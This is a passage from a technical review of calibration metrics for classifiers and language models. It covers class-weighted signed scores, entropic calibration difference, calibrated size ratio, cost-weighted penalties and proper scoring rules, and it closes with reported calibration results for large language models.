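The first sum covers the overconfident classes, and the second covers the underconfident ones. If each of the three groups in the 1,000-answer example contained all the cases of one class, two of the three classes would be overconfident. The score would be 2/3 × 0.035 − 1/3 × 0.015, or about 0.018.

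The factors K₊/K and K₋/K can make the score nonzero even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose class A makes up 90% of cases and classes B and C 5% each, and a classifier always answers "A" with a confidence of 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 90% of the time. But Ao and colleagues group cases by their true class, so the gap is −0.1 for A and +0.9 for B and C. Weighted by class frequency, the gaps are −0.09 for A and +0.09 for B and C together, which would cancel in a plain signed gap. The class-weighted score is instead +0.03, because two of the three classes count as overconfident.

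The sign of the class-weighted score showed a change that ECE did not. Ao and colleagues compared networks trained with the usual logarithmic loss and with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, focal loss changed the score from +6.4 to −5.4, so the network went from overconfident to underconfident. ECE fell from 3.77% to 3.10%, which looks like only a slight improvement. The score also changed sign on CIFAR-10. The sizes of the Tiny-ImageNet scores are doubtful, because the formula can only produce values from −1 to 1 and the paper says that these scores are not percentages.

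Ao and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling overcorrects is less convincing. They infer overcorrection from increases in the share of underconfident classes. On ImageNet, for example, temperature scaling lowered a Vision Transformer's ECE from 2.2% to 0.9% while raising that share from 48% to 61%. But temperature scaling uses one temperature for all classes, so even the best choice will leave some classes overconfident and others underconfident. When the average gap is close to zero, there will probably be many classes on each side.

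The class scores can also be used to set a separate temperature for each class. ConvMixer, an underconfident image network, had an ECE of 17.4% on ImageNet. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 8.9%, and the separate temperatures reduced it to 0.8%.

### The entropic calibration difference

Sumler and colleagues proposed the entropic calibration difference (ECD) as a measure that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For two classes, with c_i for the confidence of answer i and r_i equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the formula is

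ECD = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − r_i) × ln[c_i / (1 − c_i)].

They write it with the probability of one fixed class, but the result is the same because switching to the other class reverses the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged. Overconfidence at the two ends of the probability scale therefore doesn't cancel out, although it does in the signed gap for a fixed class.

ECD is the model's actual logarithmic loss minus the loss expected if its probabilities were correct. In the example, answers with a confidence of 0.95 would have an average loss of 0.199 if 5% of them were wrong. Because 10% are wrong, the actual loss is 0.346, which is 0.147 higher. Weighting the differences for the three groups by their shares gives a positive ECD of about 0.073, so the classifier is overconfident by this measure.

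A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 adds about 4.5 to the sum, while a right one subtracts about 0.05. Sumler and colleagues regard this as a heavier penalty for overconfidence, but the contributions cancel exactly for a calibrated model, which is right 99 times for every error at that level. For a group of answers with the same confidence, ECD is the gap multiplied by ln[c / (1 − c)], so at a confidence of 0.9, gaps of +0.05 and −0.05 give +0.11 and −0.11. ECD therefore gives more weight to gaps at high confidence, whatever their direction. Overconfidence can still produce larger values because the gap can be larger in that direction. At a confidence of 0.9, it can be as high as +0.9 but no lower than −0.1. ECD has no upper limit, but it can't fall below about −0.28.

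Of the two models with an ECE of 0.20, the one with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70% has an ECD of +0.44, and the one with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 90% has an ECD of −0.17.

At a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so ECD is zero whatever the outcomes. If 2% of patients have a disease and a program gives every patient a 0.5 probability of having it, the positive-class ECE is 0.48 but the ECD is 0. Sumler and colleagues accept this because they count complete uncertainty as "safe". However, this property makes ECD a poor measure of calibration for rare events, where a probability of 0.5 can be a serious false alarm.

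They tested ECD on two small neural networks, one predicting people's income level and the other which customers would leave a telephone company. For each measure, they simulated the values that a calibrated model would produce by chance and rejected the model if its actual value was significantly higher.

| Network and recalibration | ECE | Limit for ECE | ECD | Limit for ECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
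| Income, none | 0.070 | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.007 |
| Income, Platt scaling | 0.025 | 0.011 | −0.006 | 0.008 |
| Income, isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.016 | −0.003 | 0.008 |
| Customers, none | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| Customers, Platt scaling | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Customers, isotonic regression | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.023 |

The ECE test accepted all three versions of the customer network, while the ECD test rejected them all. Sumler and colleagues conclude that a model can be well calibrated by ECE and still make overconfident predictions. Another explanation is that the ECE test was weaker. Its limit of 0.067 allows for so much chance error that it could easily have missed real overconfidence. The Platt scaling result is also very close to the limit. The income network with Platt scaling passed the ECD test but failed the ECE test. A negative ECD always passes,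 because the test detects only overconfidence.

A network can pass this one-sided test after a change that makes its calibration worse. On ImageNet, temperature scaling raised the ECE of the network VGG-19 from 0.027 to 0.076 by making it underconfident. The recalibrated network passed the ECD test, which the original had failed.

Another flaw is that the version for more than two classes can give a calibrated model a positive score, which would normally mean overconfidence. This version uses only the probability p of the true class and averages (p − 1) × ln[p / (1 − p)]. A model that gives each of three equally common classes a probability of 1/3 is perfectly calibrated but scores +0.46. In a test, the simulated limits largely correct for this, since calibrated models get positive scores too, but the score is hard to interpret on its own.

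### The calibrated size ratio

At a confidence of 0.95, a calibrated model makes one error in every 20 answers on average. Each error at that level is therefore what one would expect from 20 answers. The calibrated size ratio (CSR), which Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose, adds up these numbers for all the errors and divides the total by the actual number of answers:

CSR = (1/N) Σ_{wrong answers} 1 / (1 − c_i).

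A calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1, and a higher value indicates overconfidence. In the example, the 60 errors at 0.95 count as 20 answers each, the 60 at 0.75 as 4 each, and the 50 at 0.55 as about 2.2 each. Dividing the total, 1,551, by the model's 1,000 answers gives a CSR of about 1.55, which means a calibrated model would need about 1,551 answers to make the same errors.

CSR varies by chance, and its standard deviation for a calibrated model is approximately

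√(Σ_i c_i / (1 − c_i)) / N.

The standard deviation is 0.11 in the example, so the ratio of 1.55 is about 4.9 standard deviations above 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use the normal distribution to convert this distance into the share of calibrated models that would get a lower ratio by chance. They call this share the probability that the confidences are risky, even though about one calibrated model in twenty would score above 95%.

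The signed gap, ECD and CSR minus 1 are all weighted averages of the same gaps. Each measure weights a gap by its group's share of answers and by a second factor, which the table shows for the example.

| Confidence | Gap | Weight in signed gap | Weight in ECD | Weight in CSR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.05 | 1 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 0.75 | −0.05 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 0.55 | +0.05 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
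| Result | | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviations above a calibrated model | | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4.9 |

ECD and CSR give stronger evidence of overconfidence here because most of the overconfidence is at the highest confidence levels, where these measures give gaps the most weight.

The weights can also change the apparent direction of the error. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.6 and gets them all right. The signed gap is −0.15, which indicates underconfidence, but ECD is +0.03, which indicates slight overconfidence. CSR is exactly 1, as it would be for a calibrated model, even though ECE is 0.25. A single number can't describe a model that errs in both directions, so the separate totals, 0.05 for overconfidence and 0.20 for underconfidence, are more useful.

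Lane describes a measure from target tracking that is similar to CSR, the normalised squared error score. It divides each squared error by the variance that the stated probability implies and, like CSR, has an expected value of 1 for a calibrated model. For the 1,000 answers, the score is 1.53, almost the same as CSR.

### How well the size ratio detects overconfidence

Martin-Maroto and colleagues ran 8,000 simulations, 100 for each combination of ten confidence distributions and eight relationships between confidence and accuracy. CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 in nearly every run where accuracy was only half the stated confidence, but it was rarely even one standard deviation above 1 when models were underconfident.

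These results are less impressive than they look, because the simulated overconfidence was severe. Accuracy was half the confidence, so a model with a confidence of 0.9 was right only 45% of the time. Milder overconfidence, with 68% accuracy at a confidence of 0.9, was harder to detect. When confidences clustered near 0 and 1, CSR exceeded three standard deviations in only 30% of the runs. Confidences very close to 1 greatly increase CSR's standard deviation, which can hide real overconfidence.

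In separate runs with calibrated models, false alarms were fairly rare. In about 10% of the runs, CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1, compared with the 16% expected under a normal distribution. With only 100 answers, however, CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 in 0.7% of the runs, about five times the expected rate.

They also tested XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on fifteen real data sets.

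| Recalibration | Average CSR | More than 1 standard deviation above 1 | More than 3 standard deviations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 0.90 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 326,167 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Martin-Maroto and colleagues call a model risky if its ratio is more than one standard deviation above 1. By that rule, about two of fifteen calibrated models would count as risky by chance, so the three cases with Platt scaling are weak evidence that it makes models risky.

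The result for isotonic regression points to a real problem. Isotonic regression can give the lowest scores a probability of exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1, so any error at either end is an event to which the model assigned a probability of 0. But the average CSR of 326,167 is not a useful measure of the problem's severity. CSR is undefined at a confidence of 1, so the analyst has to cap confidences just below 1, and the size of the ratio depends largely on the cap.

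Even without such extremes, one answer can dominate CSR. Among 1,000 answers, a single wrong one with a confidence of 0.9999 adds 10 to CSR, about 0.009 to ECD and at most 0.001 to ECE. That answer might be a dangerous error, or the test case might have the wrong label. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that if a model makes at least one error, some set of confidences gives an ECE below 1/N and a CSR above any chosen number. This result, which they present as a weakness of ECE, also shows how much CSR can depend on one case.

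The normal distribution also approximates CSR poorly at such confidences. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 0.9999. In about 90% of test sets it makes no errors, and CSR is 0. In the other 10% it makes at least one, and CSR is 10 or more. A ratio of 10 is 2.8 standard deviations above 1, so the normal distribution would predict a ratio at least that high in only about one in 450 test sets. An analyst who reports CSR should therefore also report how many errors it depends on and the highest confidence among them.

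### Weighted penalties

Someone who considers overconfidence more harmful than underconfidence can give the two parts of ECE different weights:

weighted error = a × O + b × U.

If overconfidence is three times as harmful as underconfidence, the weighted error for the 1,000 answers is 3 × 0.035 + 0.015 = 0.12. If underconfidence is three times as harmful, the weighted error is 0.035 + 3 × 0.015 = 0.08. Readers can choose their own weights if the developer publishes O and U.

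*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*, instead defines an expected calibration cost, which gives different weights to over-prediction and under-prediction of one fixed class. These weights suit rare events better because they separate missed cases from false alarms. In the paper's example, a model predicts cancer in 100 patients. Over-prediction contributes 0.0525 to ECE and under-prediction 0.015, for a total of 0.0675. If under-prediction is weighted five times as heavily as over-prediction, the expected calibration cost is 0.0525 + 5 × 0.015 = 0.1275.

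Unequal weights reward a developer for stating something other than the best estimate, as an earlier example with two possible accuracies showed. The paper proves a general rule. If the costs per unit of over-prediction and under-prediction are C_over and C_under, the statement with the lowest expected cost is the point that the true frequency falls below with probability

C_under / (C_over + C_under).

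The same rule applies to confidence. If overconfidence is penalized three times as heavily as underconfidence, the best confidence to state is the 25th percentile of the developer's estimate of the true accuracy, which the true accuracy has a 1/4 probability of falling below. Raising the stated confidence slightly adds three units of penalty if the true accuracy is lower and removes one unit if it is higher. These effects balance when the true accuracy is three times as likely to be higher as to be lower.

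For example, suppose a developer thinks that the accuracy of a group of answers is equally likely to be anything from 0.70 to 0.90. The average is 0.80, and the 25th percentile is 0.75. The expected penalty is 0.10 for a stated confidence of 0.80 but only 0.075 for 0.75. The developer therefore expects a lower penalty for stating a confidence that is 0.05 too low on average.

With equal weights, the best probability to state is the median, which can also differ from the average. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a rare event's frequency is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1. The average is 0.0109, but the median is 0.001, so even an equal penalty on the absolute gap favors stating the lower number.

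This incentive depends on uncertainty that affects a whole bin at once, such as an unknown future base rate. If a bin holds many groups whose accuracies vary independently between 0.70 and 0.90, the bin's accuracy will be close to 0.80. Stating a confidence of 0.75 for every group then produces a gap of about 0.05, and stating 0.80 gives the lowest penalty whatever the weights.

### Recalibrating with unequal costs

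*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* also uses the percentile rule in a recalibration method called MetaCal. MetaCal trains 100 models on random resamples of the training data, which gives 100 probabilities for each case. If under-prediction is penalized five times as heavily as over-prediction, MetaCal takes the 83rd percentile of each case's probabilities, then trains a final model to predict these values.

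In tests with these costs on five data sets from medicine and business, MetaCal reduced the calibration cost of decision trees by 20% to 30% compared with no recalibration. The comparison didn't include a version of MetaCal with equal costs, so some of the gain may come from combining 100 models rather than from the unequal costs.

Platt scaling provides a cleaner test, because the paper compares a version that minimises ECE with one that minimises the calibration cost. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the second version had a lower calibration cost on all five data sets, by 11% to 42%. For single decision trees, its calibration cost was lower on three data sets and higher on two.

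The paper also reports that isotonic regression, which ignores the costs, was often worse than no recalibration, and concludes that ignoring unequal costs can be counterproductive. But the unequal weights can't explain the failure for decision trees on data about credit card defaults. The calibration cost there was 0.010 without recalibration and 0.45 with isotonic regression. With weights of 1 and 5, this cost is between one and five times ECE, so ECE rose from at most 0.010 to at least 0.09. Isotonic regression therefore made the probabilities much worse even when over- and under-confidence are penalized equally.

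On the same credit card data with random forests, MetaCal raised the calibration cost from 0.060 to 0.125, while cost-aware Platt scaling lowered it to 0.055. MetaCal raises each case's probability as a precaution, but errors in individual cases partly cancel within a bin, so the added margin may have caused systematic over-prediction.

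## Proper scoring rules and the costs of decisions

Weighting overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence in ECE rewards developers for stating less confidence than they have. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they score each prediction against its outcome, and the expected score is best when the forecaster states the true probability. They also reward a model for telling cases apart, which ECE does not measure.

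### The Brier score and log loss

The two most common proper scores are the Brier score and the logarithmic loss, or log loss. For a two-class task with stated probabilities f_i and outcomes y_i (1 or 0),

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (f_i − y_i)²,

log loss = −(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln f_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − f_i)].

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 and it happens, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log loss is 0.22. If it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.64 and the log loss is 1.61. With more than two classes, log loss uses only the probability assigned to the true class, while the Brier score sums or averages the squared differences over all classes.

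To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose an event has a true frequency of c and the forecaster states s. The expected score is

c(1 − s)² + (1 − c)s² = (s − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term doesn't depend on s, so the forecaster does best by stating c. Any other statement costs an extra (s − c)². For log loss, the extra cost is

c ln(c/s) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − s)],

which is also zero only when s = c.

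A forecaster who is unsure of c does best under either score by stating its average. The developer who thought an accuracy could be anything from 0.70 to 0.90 should therefore state 0.80, not the 0.75 that a threefold penalty on overconfidence favoured. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that the absolute gap in ECE lacks this property. Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper score has the absolute gap as its extra loss, which is why V-ECE must use a different score for each prediction.

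### Splitting a score into two parts

Averaging the expected Brier score over all the values that a classifier gives splits it into two parts. With c(f) for the true frequency of positives among cases with score f,

Brier score = E[(f − c(f))²] + E[c(f)(1 − c(f))].

The first part is the calibration error, but with squared gaps instead of the absolute gaps in ECE. The second is the score that would remain after perfect recalibration, which replaces every f with c(f). Every proper score splits in the same way, but the extra loss in the first part depends on the score.

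In the example of 1,000 answers, all three gaps were 0.05 in size, so the calibration part of the Brier score is 0.05² = 0.0025. The remainder is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.127, which brings the total to 0.1295. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the Brier score by only about 2%. The corresponding parts of the log loss are 0.015 and 0.414, so perfect recalibration would lower it by about 3.5%.

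The split also explains why a program that gives everyone the base rate π no longer gets a perfect score. The calibration part of its score is 0, but the remainder is π(1 − π), the largest possible at that base rate, because the program doesn't separate the cases at all. At a base rate of 2%, its Brier score is 0.0196. That looks small, so Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing a model's score by the constant program's. A result above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than stating the base rate every time.

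### Whether proper scores solve the problem of rare classes

The table compares four sets of predictions for 10,000 cases, 1% of them positive. All four come from earlier examples.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier: calibration part | Brier: remainder | Log loss: calibration part | Log loss: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 for 500 cases, 100 of them positive; 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0 | 0.025 |
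| 0.001 for every case | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| 0.6 for every positive, 0.3 for every negative | 0.301 | 0.0907 | 0 | 0.358 | 0 |

The second forecaster narrows the search for positives to 500 cases. It has the same ECE as the constant program, but both of its proper scores are better. Its Brier score is 81% of the constant program's, and its log loss is 45%.

The third set understates the frequency of positives by a factor of ten. The Brier score is even less sensitive to this error than ECE is, because squaring a small gap makes it smaller. Miscalibration accounts for less than 1% of the Brier score but 20% of the log loss, which is 25% higher than the constant program's. Log loss is therefore a better choice than the Brier score when large relative errors in small probabilities matter.

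The detector that ranks every positive above every negative still does worse than the constant program on both totals, because proper scores are computed from its probabilities without recalibrating them. Its Brier score is about nine times the constant program's, and its log loss is more than six times as high. Only splitting the totals into their components shows that the detector would be perfect after recalibration.

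### Whether proper scores distinguish over- from underconfidence

Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time. A stated confidence of 0.99 or 0.81 is off by 0.09, so ECE penalises both equally. So does the Brier score, which is 0.0081 higher in each case than at a confidence of 0.90. Log loss is 0.144 higher at 0.99 but only 0.031 higher at 0.81, so it penalises the overconfident statement almost five times as heavily.

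However, log loss doesn't always penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an event has a frequency of 0.01, predicting 0.001 raises the average loss by 0.014, while predicting 0.1 raises it by 0.071. Both predictions are wrong by a factor of ten, but the increase is five times as large for the underconfident prediction of 0.1 because its absolute error is ten times as large.

The totals can also mislead someone looking for the direction of the error. The model with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70% has a Brier score of 0.25, while the one with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 90% has a score of 0.13. The calibration part is 0.04 for both, so the second model scores better because it is right more often, not because it is underconfident.

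### Ferrer's case for replacing ECE

Luciana Ferrer and Daniel Ramos argue that developers should choose between models by a proper score alone. If developers compare ECE and accuracy separately, one model may have the better ECE and another the better accuracy, with no rule for weighing the two. A proper score combines both aspects in one number, the average cost of acting on the model's probabilities.

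In a CIFAR-10 example from Ferrer and Ramos, a recalibrated ResNet had a top-label ECE of 0.8% and a log loss 0.101 times that of the constant program. RepVGG, a newer network, had a higher ECE of 3.2% without recalibration, but a lower relative log loss of 0.092. Choosing by ECE would therefore have favored the ResNet, even though its probabilities were worse. Recalibrating RepVGG lowered its relative log loss further, to 0.074.

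They would use calibration measures only to decide whether a model needs recalibration. For that they use the calibration loss from Ferrer's earlier paper, which is the percentage by which recalibration reduces the score. They prefer to fit the recalibrator on data separate from the test cases.

A real system with a rare class shows the advantage of log loss over ECE. The system judged whether two recordings of Australian English came from the same speaker, and the rarer answer was correct in 2% of 114,072 comparisons. Its log loss was 1.97 times the constant program's before recalibration and 0.008 times after, so miscalibration accounted for 99.6% of the loss. Its top-label ECE before recalibration was only 1.8%. Like the detector in the table, this system separated the classes almost perfectly but gave poor probabilities.

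Positive-class ECE was 8.6% here, over four times the base rate. Under-prediction can add no more than the base rate, so anyone who knew how rare the class was could already infer severe over-prediction from that figure. Ferrer and Ramos, however, say that both versions of ECE failed.

The percentage can be high even when the calibration error hardly matters. A model that is always right and states a confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.0001, and 100% of it is calibration loss. Its ECE is 0.01, which is easier to interpret because it is an average difference between probabilities. Ferrer's argument is therefore stronger against choosing models by ECE than against reporting ECE beside a proper score.

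### Proper scores as mixtures of decisions

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that a proper score for two classes is a weighted sum of the costs of simple decisions. Each decision has a threshold t, and the user acts (treats the patient, for example) if the stated probability is at least t. In the notation of *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), the cost of one case is

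L_t(s, y) = y(1 − t) if s < t, and (1 − y)t if s ≥ t.

A missed positive thus costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t. With these costs, acting is worthwhile exactly when the true probability is at least t. The score is

score(s, y) = ∫ w(t) L_t(s, y) dt, with t running from 0 to 1,

where w(t) is the weight of each threshold. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. For a positive case, for example, the integral of 2(1 − t) from s to 1 is (1 − s)². A weight of 1/[t(1 − t)] gives log loss.

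If the weight is positive at every threshold, the score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gives the best expected value. Accuracy uses a single threshold, 0.5, so it can't detect errors that don't move a probability across it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates this with formulas for combining two probability reports. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the results range from 0.55 to 0.86, which all lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5.

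Schervish's formula shows how log loss and the Brier score treat over- and under-confidence. A wrong probability causes a wrong decision only at thresholds between the stated and true probabilities. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) gives the extra cost at each of these thresholds as its distance from the true probability. When the true probability is 0.9, stating 0.99 causes errors at thresholds from 0.9 to 0.99, where log loss has weights of 11 to 101. Stating 0.81 causes errors at thresholds from 0.81 to 0.9, where the weights are only 6.5 to 11. The Brier score weights both ranges equally.

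The weights can also determine which model scores better. The bank's fraud model from an earlier example assigned a probability of 0.9 to 1,000 payments, of which 40% were fraudulent, and was calibrated on the other 99,000. Compared with a program that always predicts the base rate of 0.6%, it has a worse Brier score (0.0069 against 0.0059) but a better log loss (0.029 against 0.037). The fraud model's decisions are cheaper than the program's at thresholds between 0.002 and 0.4, and more expensive between 0.4 and 0.9. A bank that investigates any payment with at least a 5% chance of fraud should therefore keep the fraud model, as log loss suggests.

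Whether the Brier score is neutral across thresholds depends on how the costs are scaled. In Schervish's formula, the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1, and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Ferrer and Ramos instead use costs of 1/t and 1/(1 − t), which have the same ratio. On that scale, equal weights give log loss, and the Brier score gives less weight to extreme thresholds. The claim that ECE's equal penalties are neutral has the same ambiguity.

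### Choosing the weights

Someone who knows which decisions matter can choose w(t) accordingly, and the score stays proper. *ECUAS$_n$* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) does this for users who either accept a model's answer or reject it at a cost, like the office in the earlier example that could send cases for review. A wrong answer costs 1, and the rejection cost γ is unknown, so the score averages over its possible values with weights proportional to γ^(n−1). The parameter n changes how the score treats over- and under-confidence. The table shows the extra cost in a two-class task when the true accuracy is 0.9.

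| Score | Extra cost of stating 0.99 | Extra cost of stating 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| ECUAS with n = 0 | 0.281 | 0.052 |
| ECUAS with n = 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| ECUAS with n = 2 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

With n = 1, the score is four times the Brier score. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. This score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence but, unlike a weighted ECE, does not reward a developer for understating the model's confidence.

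Choosing the weights takes care because it is easy to mistake whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores the probability that an AI agent will complete its task, using weights proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). It compares the Brier score and log loss with a version with α = 2 and β = 4, and argues that an α smaller than β penalises confident but wrong predictions of success more heavily. But these values put most of the weight on low thresholds, where Schervish's formula penalises misses more than false alarms. If the weights add up to 1, an agent that states 1 and fails gets a penalty of 1/3, while one that states 0 and succeeds gets 2/3. When the true chance of success is 0.9, stating 0.81 instead of 0.9 raises the expected penalty about 30 times as much as stating 0.99 does, so in this case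 the score strongly favours underconfidence.

### A score for clinical decisions

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose a score for hospitals that know roughly how they will use a model. It has three steps:

1. Doctors fix the relative cost of a missed case and an unnecessary treatment, which sets the treatment threshold.
2. They state the lowest and highest base rates they expect among their patients.
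3. The analyst corrects the model's scores for each base rate in that range, computes the net benefit of the resulting decisions, and averages the results.

The average treats all values of the base rate's log odds within the range as equally likely. This suits rare diseases, whose frequency can differ by a factor of ten or more between populations. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

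Flores and colleagues show that the average reduces to a log loss on reweighted cases, in which any score outside a certain range counts as the nearest end of that range. Suppose doctors treat at a probability of 10%, the test data have a base rate of 2%, and the hospital expects a base rate between 1% and 5%. With the odds correction, the treatment threshold for scores on the test data is 0.183 if the hospital's base rate is 1% and 0.041 if it is 5%. A score of 0.2 has the same effect as a score of 0.9 because the doctors would treat the patient at every expected base rate. Errors count only if they change whether a score is above or below some threshold between 0.041 and 0.183.

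ECE, by contrast, penalises a gap between 0.5 and 0.9 that would never change a treatment, and gives little weight to gaps near 0.05 that would change one. However, the clinical score can't detect errors outside its range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that a score limited in this way is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because several reported probabilities can share the best expected score.

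Flores and colleagues applied their approach, with equal costs, to predictions of death in a public set of intensive-care records. AUROC was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. They split the average accuracy and found that the model separated patients who died from survivors better among African American patients but was badly miscalibrated for them, while it had almost no calibration loss for Caucasian patients. Both effects were in the same units, so they could compare their sizes. Flores and colleagues don't generalise from the result, because African American patients made up only about 10% of the data and about 10% of patients died.

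### The split has to be estimated

An analyst can compute the total Brier score or log loss directly from a test set, without bins, but splitting it into calibration error and a remainder requires the true frequency at each score, which is the same unknown that makes ECE hard to estimate. If every case has a different score and the analyst treats each outcome as the frequency at that score, the remainder is zero and the model appears to separate the classes perfectly. Adding random noise to the output of a model that gives every case the same probability would produce this result.

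A recalibrator fitted to other data avoids that mistake, but the result then depends on which recalibrator is used. In a simulation in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, a ten-class model used the wrong base rates. A recalibrator that could shift each class's scores removed 74% of the log loss. Temperature scaling removed almost none, so an analyst who relied on it would have concluded that the model was well calibrated. Top-label ECE was only 2%, so it also failed to reflect most of the miscalibration.

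On CIFAR-100, Ferrer and Ramos found a calibration loss of 0.8% for RepVGG, although its top-label ECE was 5.6%. They suggest that ECE exaggerated a small error, but accept that the recalibrator may have been inadequate. ECE was still 5.0% after recalibration, which gives some support to the second explanation.

As with V-ECE, an imperfect recalibrator fitted to separate data makes the estimate of the calibration part too low on average, and a poor one can make it negative. In a simulation with 400 cases, Ferrer and Ramos got a negative estimate when they recalibrated by histogram binning, which had fitted the noise in its training data. A rare class makes this worse because the recalibrator has few positives to learn from.

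### Unknown costs and infinite penalties

A score built around particular decisions can mislead people who face different ones. In the clinical example, suppose another hospital treats at a probability of 2% instead of 10%. The predictions that matter there lie between 0.008 and 0.040, entirely below the first hospital's range of 0.041 to 0.183. A model could have the best possible clinical score for the first hospital and still lead to poor decisions at the second.

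Flores and colleagues allow for uncertain base rates but fix the ratio of costs, because averaging over both produces formulas that are hard to compute and interpret. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* instead considers a family of possible threshold distributions and the largest extra cost that any of them would produce. This method still requires choosing the family, and using the Brier score or log loss also involves a choice, because each gives fixed weights to the thresholds.

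Another problem with log loss is that it has no upper limit. If a model gives an event a probability of 0 and it happens, the log loss for the whole test set is infinite, however good the other predictions are. Ferrer considers this an advantage in high-stakes work, since a system that gives a patient with a tumour a zero probability of having one probably shouldn't be used. But the label may be wrong, and isotonic regression can produce exact zeros from a small sample. To keep the loss finite, the analyst has to set a minimum probability, and this choice affects the result. Among 1,000 cases, one such error adds 0.014 to log loss if the minimum is one in a million and 0.035 if it is 10⁻¹⁵. It adds at most 0.001 to the Brier score. The clinical score is bounded too, because it ignores differences between probabilities outside its range.

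## What ECE shows about language models

Large language models answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Researchers can still compute top-label ECE if they have a confidence score for each answer and know whether the answer was right. They usually use ten equal-width bins.

An answer key, or a set of tests that a program must pass, usually shows whether a model's answer is right. The model's confidence is harder to obtain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three sources: the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (small pieces of text) in its answer, a number the model gives when asked how confident it is, and behaviour such as hedging. Other researchers generate several answers and use the share that agree.

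The way a model's confidence is measured can affect ECE as much as the choice of model. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) reports an ECE for GPT-4o-mini of about 0.46 using its stated confidence and about 0.80 using its token probabilities.

Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

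### How the difficulty of a test changes ECE

The two "classes" here are right and wrong answers. The base rate of right answers is the model's accuracy, so the rare class is right answers on a hard test and wrong answers on an easy one. The table shows the result for a model whose stated confidence is 0.9 for every answer.

| Answers that are right | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
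| 50% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The model knows equally little about its own errors in every row, because its confidence never separates right answers from wrong ones.

A test's difficulty also limits how much overconfidence and underconfidence can each add to ECE. On a test where a model gets 97% of the answers right, overconfidence can add at most 0.03, while underconfidence can add up to 0.97. On a test where it gets 20% right, the limits are 0.80 for overconfidence and 0.20 for underconfidence.

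Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in ECE when a test mixes easy and hard questions. For example, a model might always state a confidence of 0.9 but get every easy question right and 80% of the hard ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model's ECE is zero, even though it is underconfident by 0.1 on the easy questions and overconfident by 0.1 on the hard ones.

### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

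*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 11 models on six question sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, as people do. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | ECE |
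|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | True-or-false trivia | 78.2% | 89.8% | +11.6 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Science | 94.1% | 84.4% | −9.7 | 0.11 |
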